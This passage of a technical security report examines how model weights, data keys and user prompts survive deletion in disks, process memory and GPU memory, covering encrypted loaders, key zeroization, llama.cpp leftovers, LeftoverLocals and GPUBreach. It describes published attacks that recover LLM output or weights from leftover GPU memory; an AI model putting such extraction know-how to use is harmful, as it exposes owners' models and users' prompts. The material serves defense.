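When a program deletes a file, the file system removes its name and marks its space as free. The data stays on the disk until something overwrites it, which may take a long time on a large, mostly empty volume. Until then, anyone who can read the raw disk can recover the file.

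Overwriting the file before deleting it is a reasonable precaution on a magnetic disk but unreliable on flash storage, which most servers now use. Flash memory can't replace data in place, so the drive writes the new data to a different physical location and updates its record of where that part of the file is. A program that overwrites a 140 GB file with zeros may therefore leave much of the original in parts of the drive that the file system can't reach. The operating system can mark space as free with the TRIM command, but the drive controls when that space is erased.

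Copy-on-write file systems such as Btrfs and ZFS can also keep decrypted weights after the file is deleted. They write each change to a new location and keep the old version as long as a snapshot refers to it. Suppose an inference server has a decrypted file on an unencrypted volume from 23:55 to 00:05, and the storage system takes a snapshot at midnight. The snapshot contains the complete model, and deleting the file from the volume does not remove it from the snapshot.

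Deletion is even less reliable in a confidential VM, because the host could record every disk write as it happens, and no command inside the guest can erase that recording.

Encryption solves this if the guest encrypts the volume before writing anything to it. The old flash pages, the snapshots and the host's recording then contain ciphertext, and destroying the key makes all of them unreadable. This is called cryptographic erasure. It is also faster, because the guest destroys a 32-byte key instead of overwriting 140 GB.

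However, the owner has to destroy every copy of the key. If the host kept an old copy of a LUKS header and later obtained the passphrase, it could open the old data even after the guest had wiped the disk. The owner therefore also has to destroy the passphrase, including any copy in the KMS and its backups.

A scratch disk encrypted with a throwaway random key, like encrypted swap, has no stored passphrase to destroy, but the server must prepare its files again after every restart. A persistent cache needs a key that outlives the guest, and the owner must manage that key for as long as the cached model is valuable.

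### Decrypting as the loader reads

The loader can instead avoid creating the plaintext file by reading a piece of ciphertext, decrypting it in memory, copying the result to the GPU and reusing the memory for the next piece.

Tensorizer can load encrypted weights without putting the plaintext in a file. According to vLLM's guide, it can load weights from a disk, a web server or cloud storage directly to the GPU, using less CPU memory than usual. CoreWeave says Tensorizer encrypts the weights with a modified form of XSalsa20-Poly1305, an encryption method that also detects tampering. Loading is less direct in a confidential VM, because the CPU still has to decrypt each piece and then encrypt it again for the transfer to the GPU. Plaintext therefore passes through the guest's private memory.

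Tensorizer uses its own file format, so existing models need converting. The NVIDIA Run:ai Model Streamer avoids this conversion. NVIDIA describes it as an open-source tool that streams weights from storage into GPU memory and accepts Safetensors, the most common format for publishing language models. Standard Safetensors files are unencrypted, though, so a team would need to add a decryption step between storage and the GPU.

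### Decrypting one tensor at a time

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format that adds encryption to Safetensors. A model's weights are divided into tensors, arrays of numbers such as the weight matrix of one layer. A Safetensors file begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, shape and position, followed by the numbers, so a loader can find one tensor without reading the rest of the file. Encrypting the whole file would prevent this, so CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and encrypts each tensor separately.

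Each tensor has its own random key. A master key wraps all of these keys, and the header stores them in wrapped form. To load the model, the software:

1. reads the header and checks its digital signature
2. checks the access rules in the header and requests the master key, usually from a key broker
3. unwraps a tensor's key when the framework first asks for that tensor
4. decrypts the tensor in memory and passes it to the framework.

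An encrypted weight file can safely stay in the Hugging Face cache, since the weights in it stay encrypted. Encryption adds very little to the file's size. For Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters and 707 tensors, it added 178 kilobytes of header data.

Zhu and colleagues found that the unencrypted Qwen3-32B took 7.6 seconds to load in vLLM and the encrypted version took 112 seconds, almost 15 times as long. At that rate, an encrypted 140 GB model would take about four minutes. Their text reports an average slowdown of about 8 times across six models, but the figures in their table give an average of about 13. Once loaded, the encrypted model produced text at a speed within 3 percent of the unencrypted model's.

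The 15-fold slowdown probably overstates the effect on a first start. The researchers stored the models on a hard disk, which would need around four minutes to read the 66 GB of Qwen3-32B. The unencrypted model could have loaded in 7.6 seconds only if the file was already in the page cache, which is plausible because they repeated each test 20 times on a server with 512 GB of memory. If both versions were read from that disk, the extra 104 seconds would increase the loading time by less than half. With very fast storage, the slowdown would be closer to 15-fold.

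Most of the extra time came from copying data between buffers, not from encryption. For one tensor of about 300 megabytes, decryption took 0.055 of 0.41 seconds, and copying took nearly all the rest. Without the unnecessary copying, decrypting 140 GB at the same rate would take about 25 seconds.

The software reads the encrypted tensor into one buffer, decrypts it into a second and copies the result into a third for Python. This copying matters for leaks as well as speed, because two of the three buffers hold plaintext. When Zhu and colleagues loaded every tensor with PyTorch and no inference server, peak memory use was 195 GB, against 65 GB for the unencrypted file. A 140 GB model would need about 420 GB at that ratio.

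Peak memory use was much lower in a realistic setting, where Hugging Face's Transformers library moved the weights to the accelerator. Loading the 66 GB model used about 10 GB of CPU memory at its peak when the model was encrypted and 6 GB when it wasn't, so the CPU buffers never held more than a small part of the model at once. A full crash dump during loading would reveal much less of the model than one from a server that reads the entire model into CPU memory first, although it could still contain the master key.

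Zhu and colleagues took these measurements in ordinary use and report none from inside a TEE. They assume an attacker who has the file but not the keys. Their threat model doesn't cover one who can read the computer's memory, so the format complements a confidential VM but can't replace it.

Several choices in the format deserve attention from a model owner:

- The header reveals the names and shapes of all the tensors. Somebody with a raw GPU memory dump could use this information to work out where each layer begins and ends.
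- The key broker sends the master key itself to the loader. A leaked tensor key exposes one tensor, while a leaked master key exposes them all, and any other model that shares it. Each model should have its own.
- The header can name a local file as the source of the master key. That is convenient for testing, but in production it would leave the key on a disk.
- When a program saves a model, the library encrypts it only if the developer supplies the encryption settings. A program that loads an encrypted model, changes it and saves it with the normal command writes plaintext.

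Zhu and colleagues also suggest encrypting only the sensitive tensors. Encrypting 10 percent of the tensors added about 5 percent to the time it took to save a model, while encrypting all of them added more than 50 percent. They argue that a small share of the weights accounts for most of a model's behaviour. A model would therefore work badly without those weights, but a thief with the other 90 percent might be able to retrain the missing part. An owner who wants to keep the weights secret should encrypt every tensor.

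### Encrypted volumes and images

Some inference software can't use a special loader and has to open normal files, which an encrypted volume makes possible. After attestation, the guest unlocks the volume and the software can read the weights as ordinary files, while the disk holds only ciphertext.

Red Hat supports disk encryption inside the guest for confidential containers on a customer's own servers. A helper program receives the unformatted disk, sets up LUKS encryption and gets the key from Trustee, so the worker node never handles plaintext.

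This method also protects files the developer didn't expect. If a framework saves a converted engine or a cache on the same volume, the guest encrypts that too, whereas a special loader protects only the weights it loads. But while the volume is open, any program in the guest with permission to read the files can copy the whole model, so an attacker with a shell wouldn't need to search memory for it. The guest also has to check the LUKS header, as the flaws in eight confidential computing systems showed.

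A team could also put the weights in the container image. With ordinary Kata Containers, the worker node downloads and unpacks the image, so the host can read everything in it. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum explain that Confidential Containers moves this work into the guest, which must obtain a key before unpacking an encrypted image.

Red Hat's software unpacks images into a file system in the guest's memory, which protects the weights but uses a lot of memory. A confidential VM gets only 2 GB by default, and a container whose image doesn't fit fails to start. Red Hat's example raises the limit to 48 GB. A 140 GB model would need at least 140 GB for the image, and up to twice that if the server then read the weights into its own buffer.

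Start-up can also exceed Kubernetes' time limit, which is normally two minutes for such an operation. NVIDIA advises operators to allow more than five minutes because large images may take longer, and its *Deploy Confidential Containers* suggests 20. To download 140 GB in two minutes, the guest would need almost 1.2 GB per second. In 20 minutes, it would need about 117 MB per second, slightly less than a 1-gigabit connection can carry. These time limits are settings, not measured start-up times, and unpacking takes extra time.

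In June 2026 Red Hat was still working on encrypted images for CRI-O, the container runtime that OpenShift uses. Until that work is finished, an OpenShift team that puts weights in an image has to leave them readable to anyone with access to the registry. CoreWeave points out that keeping the weights out of the image also makes updates easier, because a new model doesn't require a new image.

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes an open-source Kubernetes design that became generally available in May 2026. Red Hat's support for confidential GPUs is still a Technology Preview, which means Red Hat doesn't yet fully support it in production. Any of these loading methods can meet NVIDIA's requirement that weights be readable only in protected memory, provided the guest doesn't later write the weights outside that memory.

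Decrypting in small pieces is the best choice for a server that can use a special loader, because it leaves no plaintext file and needs little CPU memory. The guest should still have a scratch disk encrypted with a random key, in case the framework writes an unexpected cache. For older software that requires files, a read-only encrypted volume is better, with the same kind of scratch disk for temporary output.

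## Can software reliably erase keys and decrypted buffers from memory?

An inference server usually needs the data key only until it has decrypted the weights. If it then overwrites every copy of the key, later crash dumps and heap dumps can't contain it. Overwriting a secret that a program no longer needs is called zeroization. It takes one line of code, but the compiler may delete that line, and even when the line runs, it clears only one of several copies.

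### Why a compiler may delete the clearing code

This C function fetches the data key, decrypts the weights and then sets all 32 bytes of the key to zero:

```c
void load_model(void) {
    unsigned char key[32];
    fetch_data_key(key);
    decrypt_weights(key);
    memset(key, 0, sizeof key);   /* erase the key */
}
```

Compilers make programs faster by removing work that doesn't affect the results. Nothing reads the variable `key` after the call to `memset`, and the variable ceases to exist when the function returns, so the compiler may delete the call, an optimization known as dead store elimination. The key then stays on the stack until another function overwrites it.

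*Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that the C standard lets compilers remove dead stores, which are writes to memory that the program never reads again, because it doesn't count the contents of unreachable memory as part of what a program does. GCC and Clang, the main open-source C compilers, remove dead stores even at their lowest level of optimization. A bug report on Sourceware, which hosts the development of Linux's standard C library, glibc, describes an example in a glibc function that clears a user's secret key with `memset` just before returning, under a comment about not leaving the key in memory.

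Ordinary tests don't reveal whether the compiler has removed the code that erases a secret, because the program gives the same output either way. Yang and colleagues say that the only reliable check is to inspect the compiled program by hand. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether removing a dead store (a write to memory that the program never reads) creates a new leak. Their approximate method never introduces a leak, but it keeps some stores that it could safely remove.

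### Functions that compilers leave in place

The simplest fix is to call a function that compilers must not remove. `explicit_bzero`, which began in OpenBSD and has been in glibc since 2017, fills a buffer with zeros. The C23 standard adds `memset_explicit`, which takes the same arguments as `memset`, so a developer only has to change the name. Windows provides `SecureZeroMemory`.

Before these functions were widely available, developers wrote their own, which didn't always work. Some put the call to `memset` in a separate source file, where the compiler couldn't detect that the result went unused. This fails if the developer turns on link-time optimization, which analyses all the files together. Kerberos, a network login system, used an instruction meant to make the compiler keep earlier writes to memory. It worked with GCC, but Clang could still remove the clearing code.

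Yang and colleagues examined 11 security projects as they stood in October 2016. Four used a clearing method that could fail, and another four had a sound method but didn't always use it. Only Bitcoin, OpenSSH and OpenSSL had a sound method and used it consistently. Across all 11, the compiler removed clearing code in 51 places, 32 of which handled sensitive data. Ten of those 32 were in the backup program Tarsnap, which had an effective clearing function but used plain `memset` in the file that handled its keys.

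These figures are out of date because most of the developers fixed the problems, either before or after the researchers reported them. But developers can still call the wrong function. Yang and colleagues also modified Clang to keep any write that looked like deliberate clearing, which changed the speed of standard benchmark programs by less than 1 percent. This would protect code that uses `memset` by mistake, but a model owner would have to build the server with a modified compiler.

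### Copies that the clearing call misses

`memset_explicit` clears only the buffer that the developer passes to it. Like memory locking, it misses the copies in the TLS library, the parser and the encryption library.

Other copies come from the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on. When a function needs more registers than are available, the compiler adds code that saves some of their values on the stack, which is called spilling. The kernel also saves a program's registers whenever it pauses the program to run another. Clearing the original variable does not erase these copies.

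The C library musl uses an unusual method to erase data left over from password hashing. After hashing the real password, it hashes a test password with the same function. The second run uses the same registers and stack space, so it overwrites what the first run left there. Recent versions of GCC can instead clear a function's registers and stack when it returns, if the developer requests it.

A string also leaves copies behind when it outgrows its buffer. Suppose a C++ program assembles the KMS's reply in a string with room for 120 characters, and the string already contains the key. When the program adds the 121st character, the string allocates a larger buffer, copies its contents there and releases the old one. Overwriting the string later erases the key from the new buffer but not from the old one.

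The old buffer's contents can stay in memory for a long time because of the allocator, the library code that supplies a program with memory. When a program releases a small buffer, the allocator usually keeps it for the next request instead of returning it to the kernel. It may overwrite the first few bytes with its own records, but it leaves the rest unchanged until the program reuses the space.

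### What each language can promise

| Language and method | What the developer can rely on | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| C with `explicit_bzero` or `memset_explicit` | The program overwrites the chosen buffer | Registers, stack copies, buffers released by other code |
| Rust with zeroize | The program overwrites the chosen value, automatically if the developer wants | Copies from moving or enlarging the value, registers |
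| Go with secret mode (experimental) | Go clears registers and the stack before the protected function returns, and heap memory later | Global variables, heap memory that the program still refers to |
| Java | The program can overwrite an array of bytes | Text objects, old copies of an array that Java has moved |
| Python | The program can overwrite a `bytearray` | Text and `bytes` objects, copies inside libraries |

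Rust developers commonly use a library called zeroize to clear keys from memory. Its documentation, RustCrypto's *Crate zeroize*, says the library guarantees that the compiler won't remove the clearing operation. A developer can also wrap a key in a type that clears itself when it goes out of scope, so there is no separate call to forget. If a crash kills the process before then, the key isn't cleared and can end up in the crash dump.

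RustCrypto acknowledges that its zeroize library can leave copies of a secret in memory. Rust may copy a value when the program moves it from one variable to another, and zeroize clears only the last location. If a text buffer has grown, zeroize clears the current buffer but not the ones it outgrew, so the developer should reserve enough space at the start. Version 1.9.0, which RustCrypto's *Changelog* (2026) dates to 12 June, added a function that clears a chosen number of bytes on the stack. The developer has to estimate how many bytes the code handling the secret used, and too low an estimate could leave part of the key in memory.

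Go's experimental secret mode, introduced in Go 1.26 in early 2026, covers more because the language's own runtime does the clearing. The developer passes a function to `secret.Do`. According to Go's *secret* (2026), the runtime erases the registers and stack used by that function and any function it calls, even if the function fails with a Go error called a panic. Since version 1.27, the protection also extends to goroutines, Go's lightweight threads, that start inside the function (Go, 2026).

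Go takes longer to erase heap memory. It does so only after the program has dropped every reference to the memory and the garbage collector has found that it is unused, and there is no fixed time limit for this. Secret mode also works only on Linux with common Intel, AMD and Arm processors. On other systems, `secret.Do` runs the function without any protection, so reading the source code isn't enough to tell whether a program is protected.

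A Go loader could fetch the key and decrypt the weights inside `secret.Do`, writing the weights to a buffer created outside the call so that Go doesn't treat them as temporary data. The tutorial *Go feature* advises most developers to leave secret mode to cryptographic library developers. But a library that uses secret mode internally isn't enough to protect a weight key, because the application has its own copy from the KMS.

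Erasure is less reliable in Java and Python because a program can't change a text string after creating it, and so can't overwrite a key stored as one. Java programs can store the key in a byte array and overwrite that, but the garbage collector may already have moved the array and left the old bytes behind. Keeping the key in memory outside the Java heap avoids this problem. The default version of Java's standard `destroy` method for keys only reports an error.

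Python's usual implementation doesn't move objects, so overwriting a `bytearray` erases that one copy. But web libraries normally deliver a reply as a string or a `bytes` object, neither of which can be changed, so copying the key into a `bytearray` leaves the originals in memory. For a Python server, it is therefore better to have a separate C or Rust program fetch the key and decrypt the weights.

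### Prompts left in llama.cpp's memory

In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) measured how many leftover copies accumulate in llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models. They built a set of tools called LLAnalyzer for this and assumed the attacker was another program running under the same user account.

The researchers put a new random marker, long enough to rule out a chance match, in each prompt. After the model answered, they copied the server's memory and searched it for the marker. In nine measurements over three runs, they found 13 readable copies of the prompt eight times and 14 once.

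Next, twelve tenants (clients sharing one server) sent prompts in turn, and the researchers examined memory once at the end. Prompts from 11 of the 12 remained, in 110 copies across about 10.8 MB of memory. The 10.8 MB may overstate the amount of prompt text because, according to the appendix, it is the total size of the memory regions containing a match.

Ibrahim and colleagues used a debugger to trace the copies to causes that would affect almost any C++ server. Strings outgrew their buffers, the server created temporary objects as it parsed the request and prepared the prompt, and the allocator kept the released memory. They conclude that clearing the allocator's memory alone would not be enough, because the server makes several copies before it releases any of them.

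They then modified llama.cpp to clear selected request data and the key-value cache, where a language model stores calculations about earlier text to avoid repeating them. In the same twelve-tenant test, the number of copies fell by 29 percent, to 78, and the memory involved fell by 69 percent, to about 3.35 MB. But prompts from 11 of the 12 tenants were still recoverable. Each result appears to come from a single sequence of tenants, so the percentages could vary between runs.

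Ibrahim and colleagues timed 50 requests for each of four models and found that clearing the key-value cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6 percent. Finding every copy of a prompt was harder. They inspected 56 cache cells and confirmed that the clearing code had worked on all of them, but the same prompts survived elsewhere.

Moving part of the model's work to a GPU did not keep copies out of CPU memory, because the CPU still parses each request and prepares the prompt. With one model, Qwen3.5-9B, CPU memory held nine markers after the first request and 16 after two more. In a separate test, nine remained after the server had been idle for 10 seconds.

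The study also found copies that no memory-clearing code could reach, because the software stored them by design outside the memory that the researchers were trying to clean. LM Studio, a desktop application for running models, wrote prompts to a plaintext log by default, and the researchers could still read them days later. In llama.cpp, a client with a valid password loaded another client's saved conversation in all 200 attempts.

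Ibrahim and colleagues measured copies of prompts, not keys or weights, so their count of 13 may not hold for a data key. A key normally arrives once, through different code, and skips the steps that prepare a prompt. But a key in a KMS reply also goes through a parser, growing strings and an allocator, so the same causes of copying apply. The result for tenants is a more useful guide than the count, because removing a third of the copies doesn't protect a key if one complete copy remains.

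### Ending the process

After the llama.cpp server shut down, Ibrahim and colleagues found no markers in the memory regions they had been examining. They warn that this doesn't prove the data was gone, because the regions no longer belonged to any process and the researchers did not check the underlying physical memory.

When a process ends, the kernel takes back all its memory, including buffers the allocator was keeping. Linux clears each page before giving it to another program, so that program can't read the old contents. Until then, the data normally stays in free memory, where a kernel flaw or an unfiltered kernel dump could expose it.

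The boot option `init_on_free=1` makes Linux clear memory as soon as a program or the kernel releases it. `init_on_alloc=1` clears memory when the kernel allocates it, which slows the system less but leaves old data in memory longer. Both belong in the guest's measured boot settings. Neither clears buffers that a running program has released but its allocator has kept.

glibc has a setting for those buffers, `MALLOC_PERTURB_`, which overwrites memory with a fixed pattern when the program obtains or releases it. It needs no change to the program, but its purpose is to expose programming errors, and it may not cover every release. Ibrahim and colleagues list it among the settings they tried but give no separate results for it.

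The most dependable design handles the key in a separate loader process, which also keeps it out of heap dumps of the server. When the loader exits, `init_on_free=1` makes the kernel clear every page that belonged only to the loader, including any copies of the key that the programmer didn't know about. This works only if the loader doesn't send the key to the server, write it to a file or let it reach swap. Locking the loader's memory keeps the key out of swap.

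### Keys can go, but weights have to stay

A server that restarts can attest again and request the key from the KMS, so it doesn't need to keep a copy after loading the weights. Some loading methods need the key for longer. A loader that decrypts each tensor only when the framework requests it needs the key until it has decrypted the last tensor. If the weights are on an encrypted volume, the kernel needs that volume's key for as long as the volume is open, so the guest should close the volume once the weights are on the GPU.

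The weights must stay readable while the server answers requests, so during that time software can erase only intermediate copies, such as the CPU buffers that held decrypted tensors before the transfer to the GPU. The copy in GPU memory must be scrubbed separately when the job ends.

With default settings on a 64-bit system, glibc returns a released buffer of more than 32 MiB directly to the kernel, so a 300 MB weight tensor wouldn't stay in the allocator's cache as a prompt does. However, AI frameworks often keep and reuse buffers for GPU transfers, and these can hold part of the model long after loading.

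Clearing weight buffers takes little time if the loader loads the weights in pieces. At 10 GB per second, a plausible speed for writing to memory, overwriting a 140 GB buffer takes 14 seconds. If the loader reuses one 300 MB buffer, each piece overwrites the previous one, so it only has to clear the last piece, which takes about 0.03 seconds.

### Is erasure worth the effort inside encrypted memory?

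Erasing keys and decrypted buffers arguably adds little protection in a confidential VM. The host can't read the VM's private memory, including any old keys left there. After shutdown, the next tenant can't read leftover data either, because the hardware encrypted it with a temporary key that belonged to the old VM. An attacker with administrator rights inside the guest could copy the weights directly, or wait for a restart and capture the key before the loader erases it. Yang and colleagues note that none of the erasure failures they found received its own vulnerability number, because an attacker would also need a separate flaw that exposes memory.

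Such flaws do occur, though. In January 2016 OpenSSH fixed one, CVE-2016-0777, that let a malicious server read private keys from the memory of a computer connecting to it. Yang and colleagues attribute the exposure partly to calls that should have cleared the memory but didn't. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar bug in inference software, CVE-2026-7482, which causes the model-running program Ollama to read past the end of a buffer and has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. Memory encryption doesn't stop these attacks, just as it doesn't stop leaks through heap-dump endpoints.

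Erasing the key matters most when an attacker can obtain only a little memory, because a few kilobytes could hold the whole key but almost none of the model. A full dump taken after loading is also much less dangerous if the key has been erased and the weights are only on the GPU.

The gain in time is large. Suppose a server takes four minutes to load the model and then runs for 30 days. If it erases the key after loading, the key is in memory for only this share of the time:

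4 minutes ÷ 43,200 minutes ≈ 0.009%

Crashes during those 30 days are more likely while the model is loading, when memory runs short and damaged files cause errors, so erasure reduces leaks through crash dumps by less than the percentage suggests. It is more dependable against leaks through heap-dump endpoints. An attacker who takes thousands of dumps will probably catch a key that the server keeps bringing back into memory, but will not find one that was completely and permanently erased before the dumps were taken.

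Erasing keys from memory gives less protection against leaks through logs. It can keep a key out of an error report that captures variables hours after loading, but it can't remove a key that the program has already printed. Contrast's initializer printed its secret during start-up, so clearing memory afterwards would not have kept the secret out of the logs.

A short-lived loader and one kernel option take so little effort that they are worth using even in encrypted memory. Finding every copy inside a large inference server is a poorer use of time, at least until the owner has disabled crash dumps and heap-dump endpoints. An owner who has to keep the key in the server should treat any memory that leaves the guest as if it contained the key, even if the code erases the key after use.

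## What remains in GPU memory after a job ends?

When an inference server stops, its weights stay in GPU memory until something overwrites them. Until then, the next program on that GPU may be able to read them. The data key is rarely in GPU memory, because in most designs the CPU does the decryption.

Taking a GPU core dump requires access to the program while it is running. Leftover data only requires getting the same memory afterwards.

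### Main memory, local memory and registers

A GPU stores model weights in its main memory, also called global memory, which every part of the chip can use. The chip does its calculations in compute units, each with a small, fast local memory that NVIDIA calls "shared memory". *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) gives the typical size of this local memory as 16 to 64 kilobytes per unit.

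An application sends the GPU a series of short tasks, such as multiplying two matrices. The matrices are too big for local memory, so the GPU copies in a small block of each, multiplies them and moves on to the next pair. Registers hold the individual numbers in use.

| Memory | What it holds during inference | Who should clear it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | All the weights, and stored calculations about users' prompts | The driver, after a program frees the memory or exits and before another program gets it; in NVIDIA's confidential mode, also the GPU itself when it resets |
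| Local memory | Small blocks of weights and inputs | The driver or the hardware, before another program's task starts |
| Registers | Individual numbers | The driver or the hardware, before another program's task starts |

### How drivers clear main memory

GPU software did not always clear a program's data from memory. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016) recovered data that Google Chrome, Adobe Reader, GIMP and Matlab had left in GPU memory when they exited. The attack needed no special privileges and also worked on cloud platforms.

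NVIDIA's driver now appears to clear the GPU's main memory between programs, although some of the evidence for ordinary (non-confidential) mode is indirect. A developer reported in the NVIDIA forum thread *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree* that reserving 16 GB of GPU memory took 20 to 30 milliseconds the first time. It took 300 to 400 milliseconds if the program had just freed the same amount, but pausing for one second between the two steps removed the delay. Someone replying suggested that the driver scrubs freed memory before anyone can use it again, which would explain the pattern. If scrubbing caused the whole delay, clearing 80 GB at the same speed would take about two seconds.

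A version of NVIDIA's driver source code from around 2022 fits this explanation. The driver queues pages for clearing and returns them to its memory allocator once the clearing job has finished. If clearing takes too long while the driver is shutting down the clearing system, the driver logs an error and stops waiting. Pages still in the queue might then keep their contents, so an operator who sees that error should reset the GPU before giving it to anyone else.

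The developer in the forum thread removed the delay by making the program keep freed memory for its own reuse. He assumed this also avoided the scrubbing. Skipping the scrubbing is harmless on a server that runs one owner's model. But if one process loads several owners' models in turn, one owner's weights could remain in memory that the process then uses for another's.

Scrubbing a GPU's error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair faults, prepares those bits and can erase old data as a side effect. NVIDIA's *Driver Persistence* says this scrubbing can add one to three seconds when the driver initializes a GPU. Many operators avoid the delay by keeping the driver connected to the GPU between jobs, so they can't rely on scrubbing to separate tenants.

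AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, published in February 2025, describes a flaw in the company's Linux drivers (CVE-2024-36353). The drivers failed to clear global memory, the GPU's main memory, which could let a malicious program read what another program had left there. This flaw is more relevant to model theft than the better-known leaks from local memory, because the weights are in global memory. AMD rates its severity 6.5 out of 10 and says that Linux 6.10 fixes it.

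The flaw mainly affects graphics cards and processors with built-in graphics. AMD lists most of its Instinct data-center GPUs as unaffected and doesn't believe the flaw affects products that use ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing. In the bulletin, AMD does not say how much data an attacker could recover, and it reports no exploitation.

### LeftoverLocals

LeftoverLocals, the best-known flaw that leaves data behind on GPUs, affected local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf, working at Trail of Bits, tested for it with two programs. A "writer" filled local memory with a known number, and a "listener" then read local memory without writing to it first. If the listener found the number, the GPU had not cleared its local memory in between.

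They tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. On shared Linux servers, the leak also crossed between Docker containers. The amount depended on the size of the GPU. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each:

84 × 65,536 bytes ≈ 5.5 MB

A listener could copy that much after each task. The researchers tested a language model with 7 billion parameters and about 33 layers. The leak across all the layers totaled 181 MB per query, which was enough to reconstruct the model's answer.

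The attacker used the leaked blocks to identify which public model the victim was running, then downloaded a copy. The last layer of the model turns a list of numbers into the next word or part of a word. That list was only 4 kilobytes, so it all fitted in local memory. The attacker could calculate the same word as the victim's model by combining the stolen list with the downloaded weights of the last layer.

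The reconstructed text had some missing, repeated and wrong words, but it was easy to follow. Sorensen and Khlaaf simplified the demonstration by replacing one of the multiplication routines in llama.cpp with a more conventional one. They said an attack on the original routine was possible but more complex.

The attack did not recover the model's weights. About half the data leaked from each layer was weights, or roughly 80 MB per query. The model was compressed to about 5 bits per weight and took up more than 4 GB, so one query leaked less than 2 percent of it. The last layer's weights alone were 128 MB, too much for the attacker to copy in full.

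Watching more queries might not have helped much, because the server repeats the same calculations in the same order and so probably leaves many of the same blocks behind each time. The researchers did not test this. The published attack also wouldn't work directly against a private model, because the attacker would have no public copy to take the missing weights from.

A data key would be much easier to steal this way. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketched, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and 32 bytes left in its local memory or registers would be enough to decrypt the whole model. No one has demonstrated this, but a GPU that decrypts weights needs to clear its local memory and registers as carefully as its main memory.

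### How vendors responded

NVIDIA and Arm told Sorensen and Khlaaf that their devices were not affected. Apple said its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 chip still leaked when the researchers retested it in January 2024. Qualcomm released a firmware patch for some devices.

One AMD driver cleared local memory, but as a separate task after the calculation. An attacker's task could enter the queue between the two and read the data before it was cleared. To prevent this, the GPU has to finish a calculation and clear its local memory before starting anyone else's task.

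AMD's solution is a new operating mode, which it began releasing in May 2024. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, explains that the mode stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. The mode slows the GPU down when several programs share it. It is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on after installing the update. A customer who rents a share of an AMD GPU should ask the provider whether the mode is on.

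AMD offers the same mode to protect against CVE-2024-21969, a leak from GPU registers. AMD's bulletin *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes how a malicious graphics program could read leftover pixel data. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin published the technique. The bulletin does not mention model weights.

### NVIDIA's confidential mode

Gu and colleagues explain that in ordinary mode, an administrator on the host can read the GPU's main memory directly over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. In confidential mode, the GPU places most of its memory in a "compute protected region", and a firewall blocks the host from reading that region. A small part stays outside the region for exchanging encrypted data.

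The weights inside the region are plaintext, so something has to overwrite them when the server has finished. A security processor on the GPU called SEC2 does this job:

1. When a program frees memory, the NVIDIA driver in the guest prepares commands to fill it with zeros, dividing large blocks into chunks.
2. The driver signs the commands with a key it shares with the GPU and places them in memory that the host can also access.
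3. SEC2 checks the signatures and overwrites the chunks, sending a signal after each one.
4. After the last chunk, the GPU flushes its caches and signals that the whole block is clear.

In ordinary mode, the driver sends this work to a copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, and does not need to protect the commands from the host.

As a second layer of protection, SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes all the session keys (the temporary keys for traffic between the guest and the GPU) and wipes the memory before it becomes visible on the system bus. The order matters because a host might try to read the weights by switching off confidential mode. That change takes effect only after a reset, by which time the weights should be gone.

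Gu and colleagues base their account of the reset on NVIDIA's patents. They traced the scrubbing commands on an H100, but they don't report testing whether data written to the GPU survives a reset.

### What the host can still see and change

The study found several gaps in the scrubbing process. The driver signs the commands but doesn't encrypt them, so the host can watch the guest clear its memory. The host can't alter a command without SEC2 detecting it, but it can change the semaphores, the signals that report when the work is done, because SEC2 can't encrypt what it sends back.

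A false signal could make the driver treat a page as cleared when it still held old data. Gu and colleagues do not report recovering data this way. Judging from the design, the driver might give the page to another program in the same guest, but the firewall would still keep the host out. The risk is therefore small for a guest that runs a single inference server and greater for one that runs programs for several customers.

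Recent drivers also create a key that could encrypt the scrubbing commands but do not use it. The researchers think NVIDIA may plan to use it later.

The driver encrypts the contents of the commands it sends to the GPU's control processor but leaves the headers readable, and these can show the host what type of command is running. The host might also be able to reorder, repeat or skip commands by changing the markers that show which one comes next. This could disrupt the guest's work, but it doesn't reveal the weights.

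Gu and colleagues also used the host to read the GPU's control registers, which hold settings and status information, unlike the registers used in calculations. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent of about 4.2 million reads returned zero, and another 1,042 returned some other value. NVIDIA has not published what most of its control registers do.

The most important gap in the evidence is whether the weights are secure on their way to the GPU. They reach it through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, whose main components are closed source. The researchers saw CUDA collecting encryption keys but couldn't check how it used them, and they list the security of this route as unknown. The GPU's firmware is also closed source.

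The tests covered one 80 GB GPU, but a 140 GB model needs at least two. On the H100, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode encrypts data on the PCIe connection but, for performance reasons, not on the direct links between GPUs. Someone who can tap those links might therefore see whatever the GPUs exchange, even if the GPUs clear their memory afterwards.

### Shared GPUs and hardware partitions

Many GPU services share one GPU among several users without using confidential mode. The users' programs may take turns or run at the same time, and the driver keeps their memory separate.

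In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) broke this separation on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 using Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in one row of memory by repeatedly accessing the rows beside it. The flipped bits changed the GPU's record of which memory the attacking program could use, so the program could read all of the GPU's memory, including cryptographic keys and a language model's weights.

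This attack reads memory that is still in use, so clearing it after the job doesn't help. The researchers assumed that error correction was off and found two cloud providers that rent out GPUs with that default. According to earlier work they cite, turning error correction on slows the GPU by up to 10 percent and takes up about 6 percent of its memory. Lin and colleagues did not target the high-bandwidth memory found in server GPUs such as the H100, on which nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer.

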